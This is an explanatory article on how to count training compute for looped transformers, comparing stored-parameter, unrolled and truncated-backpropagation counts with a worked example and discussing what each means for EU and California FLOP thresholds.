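# Counting training compute for models that reuse their layers, and what the count means for FLOP-threshold rules

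## What looped models are and how training compute is normally counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s, found on chip data sheets, is a speed, the number of operations per second. Researchers track training compute because language models tend to improve predictably as it increases. It is also easy to estimate for an ordinary model, since one line of arithmetic gives a fair figure from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it.

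Legislators and regulators also use this measure. The European Union treats 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The one-line estimate works for models that send each piece of text through their layers once. A looped model sends it through some of the same layers several times, so it does more arithmetic than its size suggests. How much more, and whether the extra should count, depends on what the estimate is meant to measure.

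### From text to arithmetic

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper behind the usual counting rule, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list (several thousand in a large model) is the model's width.

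The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies it by matrices, large tables of numbers whose entries are the model's parameters, or weights. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, tokens go through the layers from first to last, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. In the backward pass, the computer works from the loss back towards the first layer and calculates the gradient,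 which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Six operations per parameter and token

A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one million parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or two million in total. Matrices like this hold nearly all of a transformer's parameters and account for most of its computation, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token in the forward pass.

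The backward pass costs twice as much, for a reason that How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a layer computes Y = XW, where X is its input and W its matrix of parameters, and write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Y. The computer now needs two products:

- XᵀG, the gradient for the parameters, which the optimizer uses to update W
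- GWᵀ, the gradient for the input, which the layer below needs in order to work out its own gradients

Each product combines matrices of the same dimensions as the forward multiplication did, and each therefore costs another two operations per parameter and token. Two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass make six. Over D training tokens the total is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. An ordinary model with 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, somewhat under the lower European mark.

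The rule is an approximation even for ordinary models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the 2:1 ratio between backward and forward work a heuristic in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For instance, the first layer can skip the gradient for its input because there is no layer below it. Epoch AI also warns that counting conventions differ. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused instruction. Some measuring tools record that instruction as a single operation, so their totals are half of what 6ND gives for the same work. Chip makers usually count it as two operations in their published peak speeds, and Epoch AI does the same.

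### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission from 6ND is part of attention. The formula covers the matrices inside attention, which are ordinary parameters. But attention also compares each token with the tokens before it by multiplying one token's numbers by another's, which involves no parameters. The compute this takes grows with the context length, the amount of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues trained with contexts of 1,024 tokens and could ignore this compute, since it is small whenever the model's width is well above a twelfth of the context length.

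*How To Scale Your Model* estimates the extra compute for comparing tokens, as a fraction of the matrix work, by dividing the context length by eight times the width. For a model of width 8,192, that is about 6 percent at a context of 4,096 tokens and 100 percent at 65,536. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for writing code, counts half as much for each layer, because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones and so doesn't need half of the possible pairs. Both figures are defensible, and the choice between them barely changes the total at short contexts. A looped model repeats the comparisons on every pass through the repeated layers, so a count that leaves them out misses more compute as the number of passes grows.

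Embeddings complicate the count in a different way. The input embedding is a table with one row for each entry in the model's vocabulary, and looking up a row takes no multiplication, so these parameters add to the model's size but almost nothing to its arithmetic. The output matrix, which converts the final list of numbers into a score for each vocabulary entry, does multiply and takes the usual six operations per parameter. Researchers have not agreed on whether N should include such parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of both N and C, while the field's other founding study, the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, included them. The choice makes little difference for large models. In one of the textbook's exercises, a model of about 16 billion parameters has about 0.26 billion in its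 two vocabulary matrices, less than 2 percent.

The optimizer's own arithmetic is smaller still, because it touches each parameter once per batch, not once per token. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens for most runs, or about half a million tokens per batch. Each parameter therefore took part in roughly three million operations between updates. An update might add a few dozen more, which is negligible.

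These gaps amount to a few percent of the total for a large ordinary model with a moderate context, but looping can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

### The looped design

A looped model stores one group of layers and runs it several times on each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) divides its model into three parts, and much later work follows that layout. The prelude converts the tokens into an internal representation, the recurrent block runs repeatedly on that representation, and the coda turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The prelude and coda each have only a few layers and run once. Geiping and colleagues based the split on studies of ordinary transformers, which found that the first and last layers differ noticeably from the rest while the middle layers are largely interchangeable.

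In the version that Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, studied, the computation runs as follows, with some normalization steps left out:

s_0 = prelude(x)

s_t = block(s_0, s_(t−1)), for t = 1, 2, …, T

output = coda(s_T)

Here x is the input text, s_t is the model's internal state after loop t, and T is the number of loops. The block uses the same weights in every loop, and only the state changes.

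Feeding the prelude's output s_0 into every loop, not just the first, is called input injection. Xiong and colleagues join s_0 to the current state, which doubles its length, and use one extra matrix to shrink the result back to the model's normal width. Geiping and colleagues explain why input injection is needed by comparing it to gradient descent, a method that improves a guess step by step and needs the data as well as the latest guess at each step. If the input entered only at the start, the repeated process would not be stable, and its result would depend only on its starting state. Their model starts each run from a random state, which pushes the loops to settle on the same result from any starting point.

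Looped models can still be unstable to train. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) saw looped models diverge during training in *Parcae* as the internal state grew from one pass to the next. They traced the failure to the parameters that carry the old state into the new one, and fixed it by constraining those parameters so that repeated passes cannot amplify the state without limit.

The number of loops can vary during training. Geiping and colleagues drew it at random, usually near a chosen average but occasionally much higher, so that users could later choose how many loops to run. Other designs let each token stop after a different number of loops. In both cases, T in a compute estimate has to be the average number of loops over the whole training run, and the finished model's weights file does not contain this average.

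### Why developers loop

Looping is attractive mainly because it saves memory. Making an ordinary model deeper adds weights that the machine running it has to hold, while a looped model gains depth by reusing the weights it already has. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a model of k layers looped L times nearly matched an ordinary model with k × L distinct layers on synthetic problems such as addition. Prairie and colleagues link the interest in looping to the growing share of computing that goes into running models, and to the spread of models onto small devices, where memory is limited.

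Training can benefit too. When thousands of chips train one model, they must keep exchanging information about its parameters. Geiping and colleagues note that a model that does more arithmetic per parameter needs less of this communication relative to its computation, which especially helps when the connections between chips are slow. They also hoped that a network that does a lot of computation with few parameters would learn general methods for solving problems and memorize less.

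Some evidence supports that division of labour. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), which announces a looped model that fits on a laptop, reports tests on a research version with an adjustable number of loops. More loops raised its scores on long-context tasks but not on tests of factual knowledge. The company attributes this to knowledge depending mostly on the total number of parameters, which looping doesn't change.

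Looping does not reduce the compute needed for training, at least when the developer is free to choose the model's size. Xiong and colleagues fitted a statistical law to several hundred training runs and found that ordinary models do better when compute is the only constraint. In their direct comparison, a looped model with 344 million parameters and two passes reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.37 for an ordinary model with 471 million. The looped model had 27 percent fewer parameters but used 8 percent more training compute. A developer who is short of memory may well accept the extra compute in exchange for a smaller model.

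*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of distinct layers with one block that ran repeatedly. It also added a halting mechanism, which Alex Graves had introduced in 2016 for an older type of network, so that difficult tokens could receive more passes than easy ones. On a set of simple reading tasks, the model averaged 2.3 passes when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. Many later versions kept the shared weights but dropped the halting, as *Universal Transformers Need Memory* recounts. Interest picked up again in 2025, when Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model of 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. Xiong and colleagues report that another looped project reached 7.7 trillion. Commercial releases followed in 2026. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which the machine-learning writer Raschka describes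 as the first notable open-weight model of this kind, runs its 22 layers twice and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. Inkling 2 Mini came out on 20 November, and three days later Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, reported the first looped model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already been rumoured to use the technique, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated this as a rumour in September.

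### Where 6ND stops working

The derivation of 6ND counts two forward operations per parameter per token because each parameter is used once for each token. In a looped model, this is true only of the prelude and the coda. The recurrent block uses each of its parameters T times per token, with a multiplication and an addition each time.

According to Epoch AI's guide, twice the parameter count is a reasonable estimate of the operations in a forward pass if "we know there is no parameter sharing". The guide treats twice the number of connections as a safer estimate, because a weight used in several places is counted each time. The same issue arose long before looped language models in image-recognition networks, many of which apply one small set of weights across a whole picture. Doubling the parameter count overestimates the operations in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of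 their many blocks of weights for each token, so Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active experts.

The backward pass needs its own correction. Epoch AI applies the 1:2 ratio of forward to backward work only to "non-recurrent dense models". The ratio can fail for looped models because many developers save computation and memory by sending gradients back through only the last few loops, a practice called truncated backpropagation. The earlier loops then add forward operations but no backward operations.

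So it is no longer obvious which number to use for N. Published figures for Inkling 2 Mini, also a mixture-of-experts model, already differ. Thinking Machines Lab reports 3.4 billion active parameters and 5.4 billion "weight activations" per token, while Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives 5.4 billion as the active parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues already faced this difficulty in the 2020 paper that introduced the rule. In an appendix, they compared looped transformers with standard ones and found that the looped models performed slightly better at equal parameter counts but slightly worse per FLOP when the reuse was counted.

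### An example model

An invented model makes it possible to apply each way of counting to the same case. Its specification is:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N_once | Parameters used once per token (prelude and coda) | 10 billion |
| N_rec | Parameters in the recurrent block | 30 billion |
| T | Loops run forward | 4 |
| B | Loops that receive gradients | 2 |
| D | Training tokens | 15 trillion |

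The values are plausible for a looped model in late 2026, though larger than those of the published research models. Fifteen trillion tokens lies between the 7.7 trillion of the 2025 project and the 28 trillion of Nanbeige4.2-3B. The example sends gradients through half of the loops, as Prairie and colleagues did. Its recurrent block is relatively large, holding three quarters of the parameters, compared with a little over half in the models that Xiong and colleagues trained. A larger block widens the gap between the compute counts.

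To keep the arithmetic simple, the example model has no mixture-of-experts layers and runs exactly four loops on every token. Its parameter counts exclude embeddings, and its context is short enough that the count can leave out the compute used to compare tokens with each other.

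## The case for counting stored parameters

The simplest choice of N for a looped model is the number of weights in the model file, with each weight counted once however often the model uses it. The example model stores 10 billion parameters in its prelude and coda and 30 billion in its recurrent block, or 40 billion in all. The usual formula then gives

6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

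which is well below the European mark of 10^25. The calculation ignores the loops entirely, but there are good arguments for it.

One reason to count stored parameters is convenience. Anyone with the weights file can add up the sizes of its matrices, and two people who do so will get the same number once they agree on how to treat embeddings. They don't need training logs, or to know how many loops the developer ran or how many of those loops received gradients. A regulator who also knows the number of training tokens can apply 6ND immediately, and the EU's guidance includes a formula of this form.

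Counting stored parameters is less convenient than it looks. The weights file contains neither the token count nor the number of loops, so the regulator has to ask the developer for the token count anyway and could ask for the number of loops at the same time. If the weights are private, the developer has to supply the parameter count too. Using the stored count saves significant work mainly when the number of loops varied during training, because the average is then available only from training records.

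### Memory and knowledge

A better argument is that the stored count measures how much memory the weights need, which matters in its own right. At two bytes per weight, the example model's weights take up 80 gigabytes. An ordinary model with separate weights for each of the four passes would have 130 billion parameters and need 260 gigabytes. Developers loop layers largely to save that memory, and only the stored count reflects the saving.

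On small devices, the stored count can predict speed better than the amount of arithmetic does. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) discuss MobileLLM, a 125-million-parameter model for phones. One version runs each of its 30 layers twice in a row. On an iPhone 13 it took 16.0 milliseconds per run, against 15.6 for the version without repetition and 29.0 for a model with 60 distinct layers. Doubling the layer passes added almost no time, probably because fetching weights from memory takes up much of each run, and the phone has to fetch a repeated layer only once.

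Weights are only part of the memory a model needs, however. Le and colleagues point out that a running model also needs space for temporary results and for the attention cache, which holds information about earlier tokens. In training the gap is wider. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer it goes through, and Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, note that these take up as much space in a model with shared weights as in a similar model without sharing. (Truncated backpropagation reduces this, since the early loops don't have to keep their results.)

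The stored count also seems to limit how much a model can know. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) traces the usual measurement to Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented biographies to test how many facts a model can memorize. They found that a model with enough training can store about two bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly the same figure with and without loops. If that figure holds at larger scales, the example model can store about 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes, however many loops it runs.

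But capability is more than stored facts, and Zhu and colleagues also found that looping made models much better at combining the facts they had. To help separate the two effects, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained a 24-layer model, a shallower model, and a looped version of the shallower model that repeated its layers until it had made 24 layer passes. The looped model had as many parameters as the shallow model and did as much arithmetic as the deep one.

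The looped model with 12 layers run twice averaged 34.3 percent on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 percent for the 24-layer model. But its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was worse, at 7.90 against 7.40. The advantage in mathematics was not consistent. Le and colleagues calculate that the versions with 8, 6 and 4 distinct layers scored 0.9 points lower, 0.5 points higher and 4.5 points lower than the 24-layer model. All four looped versions did beat the shallow models with the same number of layers, so the extra passes improved performance in a way that the stored parameter count doesn't reflect.

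### Comparisons at equal size

Researchers usually label looped models by the number of parameters they store and compare them on that basis. Zhu and colleagues trained two Ouro models, labeled 1.4B and 2.6B, on 7.7 trillion tokens and report that they match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports that a looped model with 477 million parameters outperformed an ordinary one with a billion. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), looped models at three sizes reached slightly lower losses than ordinary models of the same depth, while storing 40 to 56 percent as many weights outside the embeddings.

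Prairie and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons at equal size. They built ordinary transformers at four sizes and a looped version of each, called Parcae, which repeats the middle third of the layers eight times on average. Each pair trained on the same number of tokens. The parameters that control the loop increased the total by only 0.35 percent at the largest size. They tuned the learning rate for the ordinary models and reused it for the looped ones, so any bias from tuning probably favoured the ordinary models.

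At 1.3 billion parameters and 104 billion tokens, looping raised the score on Core, a set of 22 language, knowledge and reasoning tests, by 2.99 points. On Core-Extended, which has about twice as many tests, the score rose from 15.90 to 17.08. The Core results for all four sizes were:

| Stored parameters | Ordinary model | Looped model | Share of the gap to the next ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
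| 140 million | 13.00 | 14.04 | 23.3% |
| 370 million | 17.46 | 20.00 | 51.2% |
| 770 million | 22.42 | 25.07 | 87.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 25.45 | 28.44 | no larger model |

The paper's abstract describes the best of these results as up to 87.5 percent of the quality of a transformer twice the size. That figure is the share of a gap in Core scores that looping closed. The looped 770-million-parameter model gained 2.65 of the 3.03 points that separate the ordinary models of 770 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Its score was 98.5 percent of the larger model's. The larger model is about 1.7 times the size, not twice. On Core-Extended, looping closed at most 58.2 percent of the gap. Even so, looping gives a developer who can fit only 770 million parameters on a device most of the benefit of a much larger model, at least on Core.

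This comparison holds size and data equal, but not compute. The formula with stored parameters gives about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for each of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Yet the ordinary model sends each token through 24 layers, while the looped model averages 80 layer passes per token (eight in the prelude, 64 in the loops and eight in the coda). Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

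Prairie and colleagues tested this with their two smaller sizes by fixing the compute budget and using it either for loops or for more training text. With 370 million parameters and a budget of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP, more text worked better, scoring 16.8 on Core against 15.2 for looping. The two tied at twice that budget, and at four times the budget looping scored higher, 20.1 against 18.1. So looping can be a better use of compute than more text when the model's size is fixed and the budget is large. The test did not allow for a larger ordinary model, and when Xiong and colleagues allowed that, ordinary models did better than looped ones.

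Some researchers now match models on several quantities at once. *SMELT* (2026) matches looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models on training compute, total parameters and attention cache. In one example, the looped model makes 18 layer passes where the ordinary one makes 12. The researchers narrowed its layers to bring the compute back down, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the parameters lost by narrowing. They needed these adjustments because models with the same number of parameters can require different amounts of compute.

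### ALBERT

Researchers already had a clear example of the difference between size and cost in 2019. BERT, an influential language model from Google, came in a large version with 334 million parameters. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, kept its general design but used the same weights in every layer, so that the model in effect ran a single layer 12 or 24 times. They also shrank the embedding table. Their paper gives these sizes and training speeds, with speed measured as how fast the model worked through the training data on the same number of chips:

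| Model | Stored parameters | Layer passes | Width | Speed relative to BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 12 | 768 | 4.7 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 million | 12 | 768 | 5.6 |
| BERT-large | 334 million | 24 | 1,024 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 million | 24 | 1,024 | 1.7 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 60 million | 24 | 2,048 | 0.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 12 | 4,096 | 0.3 |

BERT-large and ALBERT-large have the same width and number of layer passes. ALBERT-large stores about one eighteenth as many parameters, but it trained only 1.7 times as fast. Lan and colleagues attribute the speedup partly to fewer computations and partly to less communication between chips.

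The saving was so small because sharing weights made the file smaller but left the work inside the layers unchanged. In both designs, a layer of width H has about 12H² weights, with 4H² in the attention part and 8H² in the feed-forward part. That is about 12.6 million weights at a width of 1,024. BERT-large stores 24 such layers, or about 300 million weights, and uses each weight once per token. ALBERT-large stores one layer and uses it 24 times per token, which is also about 300 million uses.

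ALBERT-xxlarge is a more striking case, because its developers used the parameters they had saved to make the layer wider. It stores 30 percent fewer parameters than BERT-large but trained about three times more slowly. By the same calculation, its single layer has about 200 million weights and runs 12 times, which gives 2.4 billion weight uses per token, eight times as many as in BERT-large. *Lessons on Parameter Sharing across Layers in Transformers* (2021) makes the same point about the Universal Transformer, which needs much more computing time than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters because its one layer has to be so large.

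*ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a rival to both models, estimates that training took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP for ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, and 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with 356 million parameters and a longer training run. ALBERT therefore took about ten times the compute with a third fewer parameters. Training length also affects these totals, so parameter sharing may not explain the whole difference.

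The extra computation also explains part of ALBERT's success. After the same number of training steps, ALBERT-xxlarge beat BERT-large by 3.5 points on an average of five language tests. When Lan and colleagues instead trained both models for about the same time, 32 hours for ALBERT and 34 for BERT, the lead fell to 1.5 points.

ALBERT offers some support for using the stored count as a guide to quality. In a separate test, the researchers kept the depth and width of a base-size model fixed and varied only the sharing. Sharing every layer cut the parameters from 89 million to 12 million and lowered the average score from 81.6 to 80.1. Distinct weights evidently helped, though the model with less than a seventh of the parameters lost only 1.5 points.

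Dehghani, who had also led the work on the Universal Transformer, and colleagues concluded from such models that sharing parameters reduces the number of trainable weights but does not change the FLOP count or the speed. They thought the parameter count helps show whether a model fits in memory, but is unlikely to be useful on its own as a measure of the resources a model needs. They also observed that researchers kept matching models by parameter count to make comparisons "fair", even when one model was slower.

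### How the error grows

The size of the error depends on the number of loops and on how much of the model is inside them. Write ρ for the recurrent block's share of the stored parameters, N_rec / (N_once + N_rec). Dividing the number of parameter uses per token in a forward pass, N_once + T × N_rec, by the stored count gives

1 + (T − 1)ρ

The stored count is too low by this factor. Some values are:

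| Recurrent block's share | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The models that Xiong and colleagues trained have shares of 51 to 56 percent, close to the first row. The last row describes models that loop all their layers, as ALBERT and Ouro do. The example model has a share of 75 percent and four loops, so its forward pass takes 3.25 times as many operations as the number calculated from its stored parameters. The same factor applies to all of training if gradients flow back through every loop, but truncated backpropagation makes it smaller.

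The stored count also doesn't change with the number of loops. If the example model's developer had run 16 loops instead of four, the factor for the forward pass would be 12.25, but the formula would still give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The stored count is the right number for checking whether a model fits on a device, and probably for estimating how many facts it can hold, but a rule based on the amount of arithmetic also needs to count the passes.

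## The case for counting every operation executed

The most literal measure of training compute counts every operation the training run performs. For a looped model, this means counting every repeated pass through the recurrent block, separately from the prelude and coda.

Arithmetic and model size can come apart in either direction. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, calculated the cost of running looped models of two designs. One design shortens the recurrent block as the number of loops rises, so that every model makes 20 layer passes. The other keeps the block at full length and repeats it. For models of the same width and a context of about 4,000 tokens, their figures include:

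| Model | Stored parameters | Layer passes | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,136 million | 20 | 3.1 billion |
| Eight loops, shortened block | 350 million | 20 | 3.3 billion |
| Eight loops, full block | 1,146 million | 132 | 20.0 billion |

The model with the shortened block stores less than a third as many parameters as the ordinary one but needs slightly more arithmetic, because a small extra matrix feeds the prelude's output into every loop. The model with the full block is almost the same size as the ordinary one but needs 6.4 times as much arithmetic. Training roughly triples the arithmetic for all three models if gradients flow through every loop, so the ratios stay about the same.

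Besides N_once, N_rec and D, an operation count requires the number of loops the model ran forward and the number that received gradients. In the example model, getting only the number of loops that received gradients wrong can change the total by almost half.

### When every loop receives gradients

In the forward pass, the prelude and coda run once and take 2N_once operations per token. Each loop takes 2N_rec, so T loops take 2T × N_rec. Full backpropagation then sends gradients back through all T loops.

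The backward pass then goes through the coda, the loops from last to first, and the prelude. Sharing weights saves no arithmetic here, because each loop receives a different input and so needs its own gradient for the shared weights, as well as a gradient for that input. Computing these two gradients takes 4N_rec operations per loop. The software then sums the weight gradients, which takes little compute, and the optimizer makes one update from the sum. The prelude needs only one backward pass even though its output enters every loop, because the software can first sum the gradients that come back from the loops.

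The backward pass therefore costs twice as much as the forward pass, as in an ordinary model, and the total is

C = 6(N_once + T × N_rec)D

Schwethelm and colleagues use this count, with attention and the output matrix added, for their main experiments. The sum in brackets is the number of unrolled parameters, which counts each parameter once for every time the model uses it on a token. The example model has 10 + 4 × 30 = 130 billion unrolled parameters, which gives

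6 × 130 billion × 15 trillion = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the 3.6 × 10^24 that the stored count gives, and above the European threshold of 10^25. But the figure is too high, because the example model backpropagates through only two of its four loops.

### How truncated backpropagation works

Truncated backpropagation runs all T loops forward but sends gradients back through only the last B. With four loops and two gradient loops, one training step goes as follows:

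1. The prelude processes the text and produces the starting state s_0.
2. Loops 1 and 2 run forward, and the software does not keep their intermediate results.
3. The software detaches the state s_2. It keeps the numbers but not the record of how it calculated them, and from then on treats them as constants.
4. Loops 3 and 4 and the coda run forward, and the software saves their intermediate results.
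5. The backward pass goes from the loss through the coda, loop 4 and loop 3, and stops at s_2.
6. The optimizer updates the shared weights using the gradients from loops 3 and 4.

The update still changes all four loops because they share one set of weights, and the finished model runs all four when people use it.

Developers truncate backpropagation to save time and memory. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted ordinary models into looped ones that ran up to 32 loops on average, and sent gradients through at most the last eight. They note that this shortens training and allows very high loop counts without running out of chip memory. With truncation, the memory for intermediate results grows with the number of loops that gradients pass through (B), not the total number of loops (T). According to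 a survey of training recipes by Xiong and colleagues, small looped models for reasoning puzzles often send gradients through only the last loop.

However, truncated gradients are biased. Changing a shared weight alters the result of every loop, and changes in early loops also affect later ones. The full gradient adds up one contribution from each loop, while the truncated gradient leaves out the first T − B. Unlike random noise, this error doesn't average out with more training text.

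An invented model with a single weight w shows how the size of the error can vary. Suppose each loop multiplies the state by w and adds 1, so that s_t = w × s_(t−1) + 1, starting from s_0 = 1. If w is 0.5, the four loops contribute 0.125, 0.375, 0.875 and 1.875 to the gradient of the final state. The last two supply 2.75 of the total of 3.25, or 85 percent. If w is 0.9, the last two supply only 72 percent, because the effect of early loops fades more slowly. Truncation makes the gradient too small in this example, and in a model with billions of weights it can also change the direction of the update.

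Xiong and colleagues describe the usual argument that this error is tolerable. If the state settles towards a fixed point, and each loop shrinks small differences in its input, the contributions of earlier loops to the gradient shrink by a roughly constant factor with each step back, so the gradient from the last few loops is close to the full one. But they note that looped language models usually train with only a few loops, so the state may never get close to a fixed point, and that even a small bias enters every update, with an unknown cumulative effect. The gradient for the coda is exact in any case, since the coda comes after all the loops.

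Despite the bias, truncation can still pay off if the developer spends the saved compute on a larger model or more text.

### Counting a truncated run

A loop that receives gradients costs six operations per parameter and token, two forward and four backward. A detached loop costs only the two forward operations. With B loops of the first kind and T − B of the second, each recurrent parameter takes part in 6B + 2(T − B) = 2T + 4B operations per token. Adding the prelude and coda gives

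C = [6N_once + (2T + 4B)N_rec]D

Xiong and colleagues use the same formula. It reduces to the formula for full backpropagation when B equals T, and to 6ND when there is a single loop. For the example model, the bracket is 6 × 10 billion + 16 × 30 billion = 540 billion operations per token. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Changing only the number of loops that receive gradients gives these totals:

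| Loops run forward | Loops with gradients | Operations per recurrent parameter and token | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 1.17 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The model's training compute is 19 percent below the European threshold, but an analyst who knew that the model ran four loops and assumed that all of them received gradients would estimate it at 17 percent above.

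It can help to express the result as the size of an ordinary model that would take the same compute to train on the same text. Dividing 540 billion by six gives 90 billion parameters for the example model, compared with 40 billion stored and 130 billion unrolled. For a given model and amount of text, training compute depends only on T + 2B, so eight forward loops with gradients through two take the same compute as four with gradients through all four. Xiong and colleagues used pairs like this to compare training methods at equal compute.

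In an appendix, Schwethelm and colleagues write that skipping the backward pass saves "roughly half" the operations of a full loop. But their accompanying formula counts two operations per parameter for a detached loop and six for a full loop, a saving of two thirds. Anyone who took "half" literally would count three operations per parameter for a detached loop and get 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model, which is 11 percent too high.

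They also report that truncating half of the loops saved about 30 percent of the training compute per token. Their formula gives about 27 percent, because truncation doesn't reduce compute in the prelude or coda. Including attention and the output matrix lowers the saving to about 24 percent for a model of width 640. Their training runs agree with the lower figure. At equal compute, the truncated runs processed a median of 1.315 times as many tokens as the full ones, which implies 24 percent fewer operations per token. The reported 30 percent may be this increase in tokens rather than the saving in compute per token.

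### Reconciling the published notations

Papers on looped models write the same count with conflicting notation. McLeish and colleagues split the unrolled parameters into N1, which receive gradients, and N2, which run forward only, for a total of (6N1 + 2N2)D. Prairie and colleagues swap the two symbols, so their formula is (2N1 + 6N2)D. They say that it matches the earlier paper's method, and it does once the labels are swapped, except for the output weights.

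In the symbols used for the example model, the group with gradients contains N_once + B × N_rec parameters, and the forward-only group contains (T − B)N_rec. That is 70 billion and 60 billion, and 6 × 70 + 2 × 60 gives the same 540 billion operations per token as before. The four papers compare as follows:

| Source | Forward loops | Gradient loops | Unrolled parameters with gradients | Forward-only unrolled parameters | Output weights |
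|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues | r | at most 8 | N1 | N2 | left out |
| Prairie and colleagues | T, with mean μ_rec | μ_bwd | N2 | N1 | included |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | r | r_bwd | no symbol | no symbol | added separately |
| Xiong and colleagues | T | B | no symbol | no symbol | added separately |

Putting one paper's values into the other's formula can cause a large error. For the example model, the result would be only 7 percent too low because the two groups are nearly the same size. But for a model that runs 32 loops and sends gradients through eight, the formula would give 160 operations per parameter and token for the recurrent block, when the correct number is 96.

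Whether to count the output weights matters most for small models. In the smallest looped model that Prairie and colleagues compared with ordinary transformers, the output matrix has about 25 million parameters and adds roughly 24 percent to the matrix work in the layers. In their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, it adds about 3 percent. Leaving out the output matrix is therefore reasonable for a model near a legal threshold but can distort comparisons between small research models.

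The term "effective parameters" also causes confusion. Prairie et al. and McLeish et al. use it for unrolled parameters, while Schwethelm et al. and Xiong et al. use it for the size of an ordinary model that reaches the same loss, which is usually much smaller. Multiplying that second number by 6D does not give the training compute.

### Loop counts that change during training

When developers draw the number of loops at random, the forward cost depends only on the average. The backward cost is harder to work out if they also cap the number of loops that receive gradients. With a cap of k, a pass with T loops sends gradients through T of them if T is below the cap, and through k otherwise. The average cost per token is

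6N_once + [2 × average of T + 4 × average of min(T, k)] × N_rec

Averaging T before applying the cap on loops that receive gradients can give the wrong operation count. Suppose the model runs either two or 14 loops, equally often, and the cap is eight. A two-loop pass takes 2 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 12 operations per recurrent parameter and token, and a 14-loop pass takes 2 × 14 + 4 × 8 = 60, so the true average is 36. Averaging T first gives eight loops, all within the cap, and a count of 2 × 8 + 4 × 8 = 48, which is a third too high.

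The shortcut never underestimates compute, because passes that run past the cap cannot make up for the gradient loops missing from shorter passes. How much it overestimates compute depends on how often T falls below the cap. In their main comparison with ordinary transformers, Prairie and colleagues drew T from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for random counts, with a mean of eight and a cap of four. Few draws fall below four, so the error is under 1 percent. In a separate test, they set both the mean and the cap to eight. The number of gradient loops then averaged about 6.9, so the shortcut overestimates the recurrent block's compute by about 10 percent.

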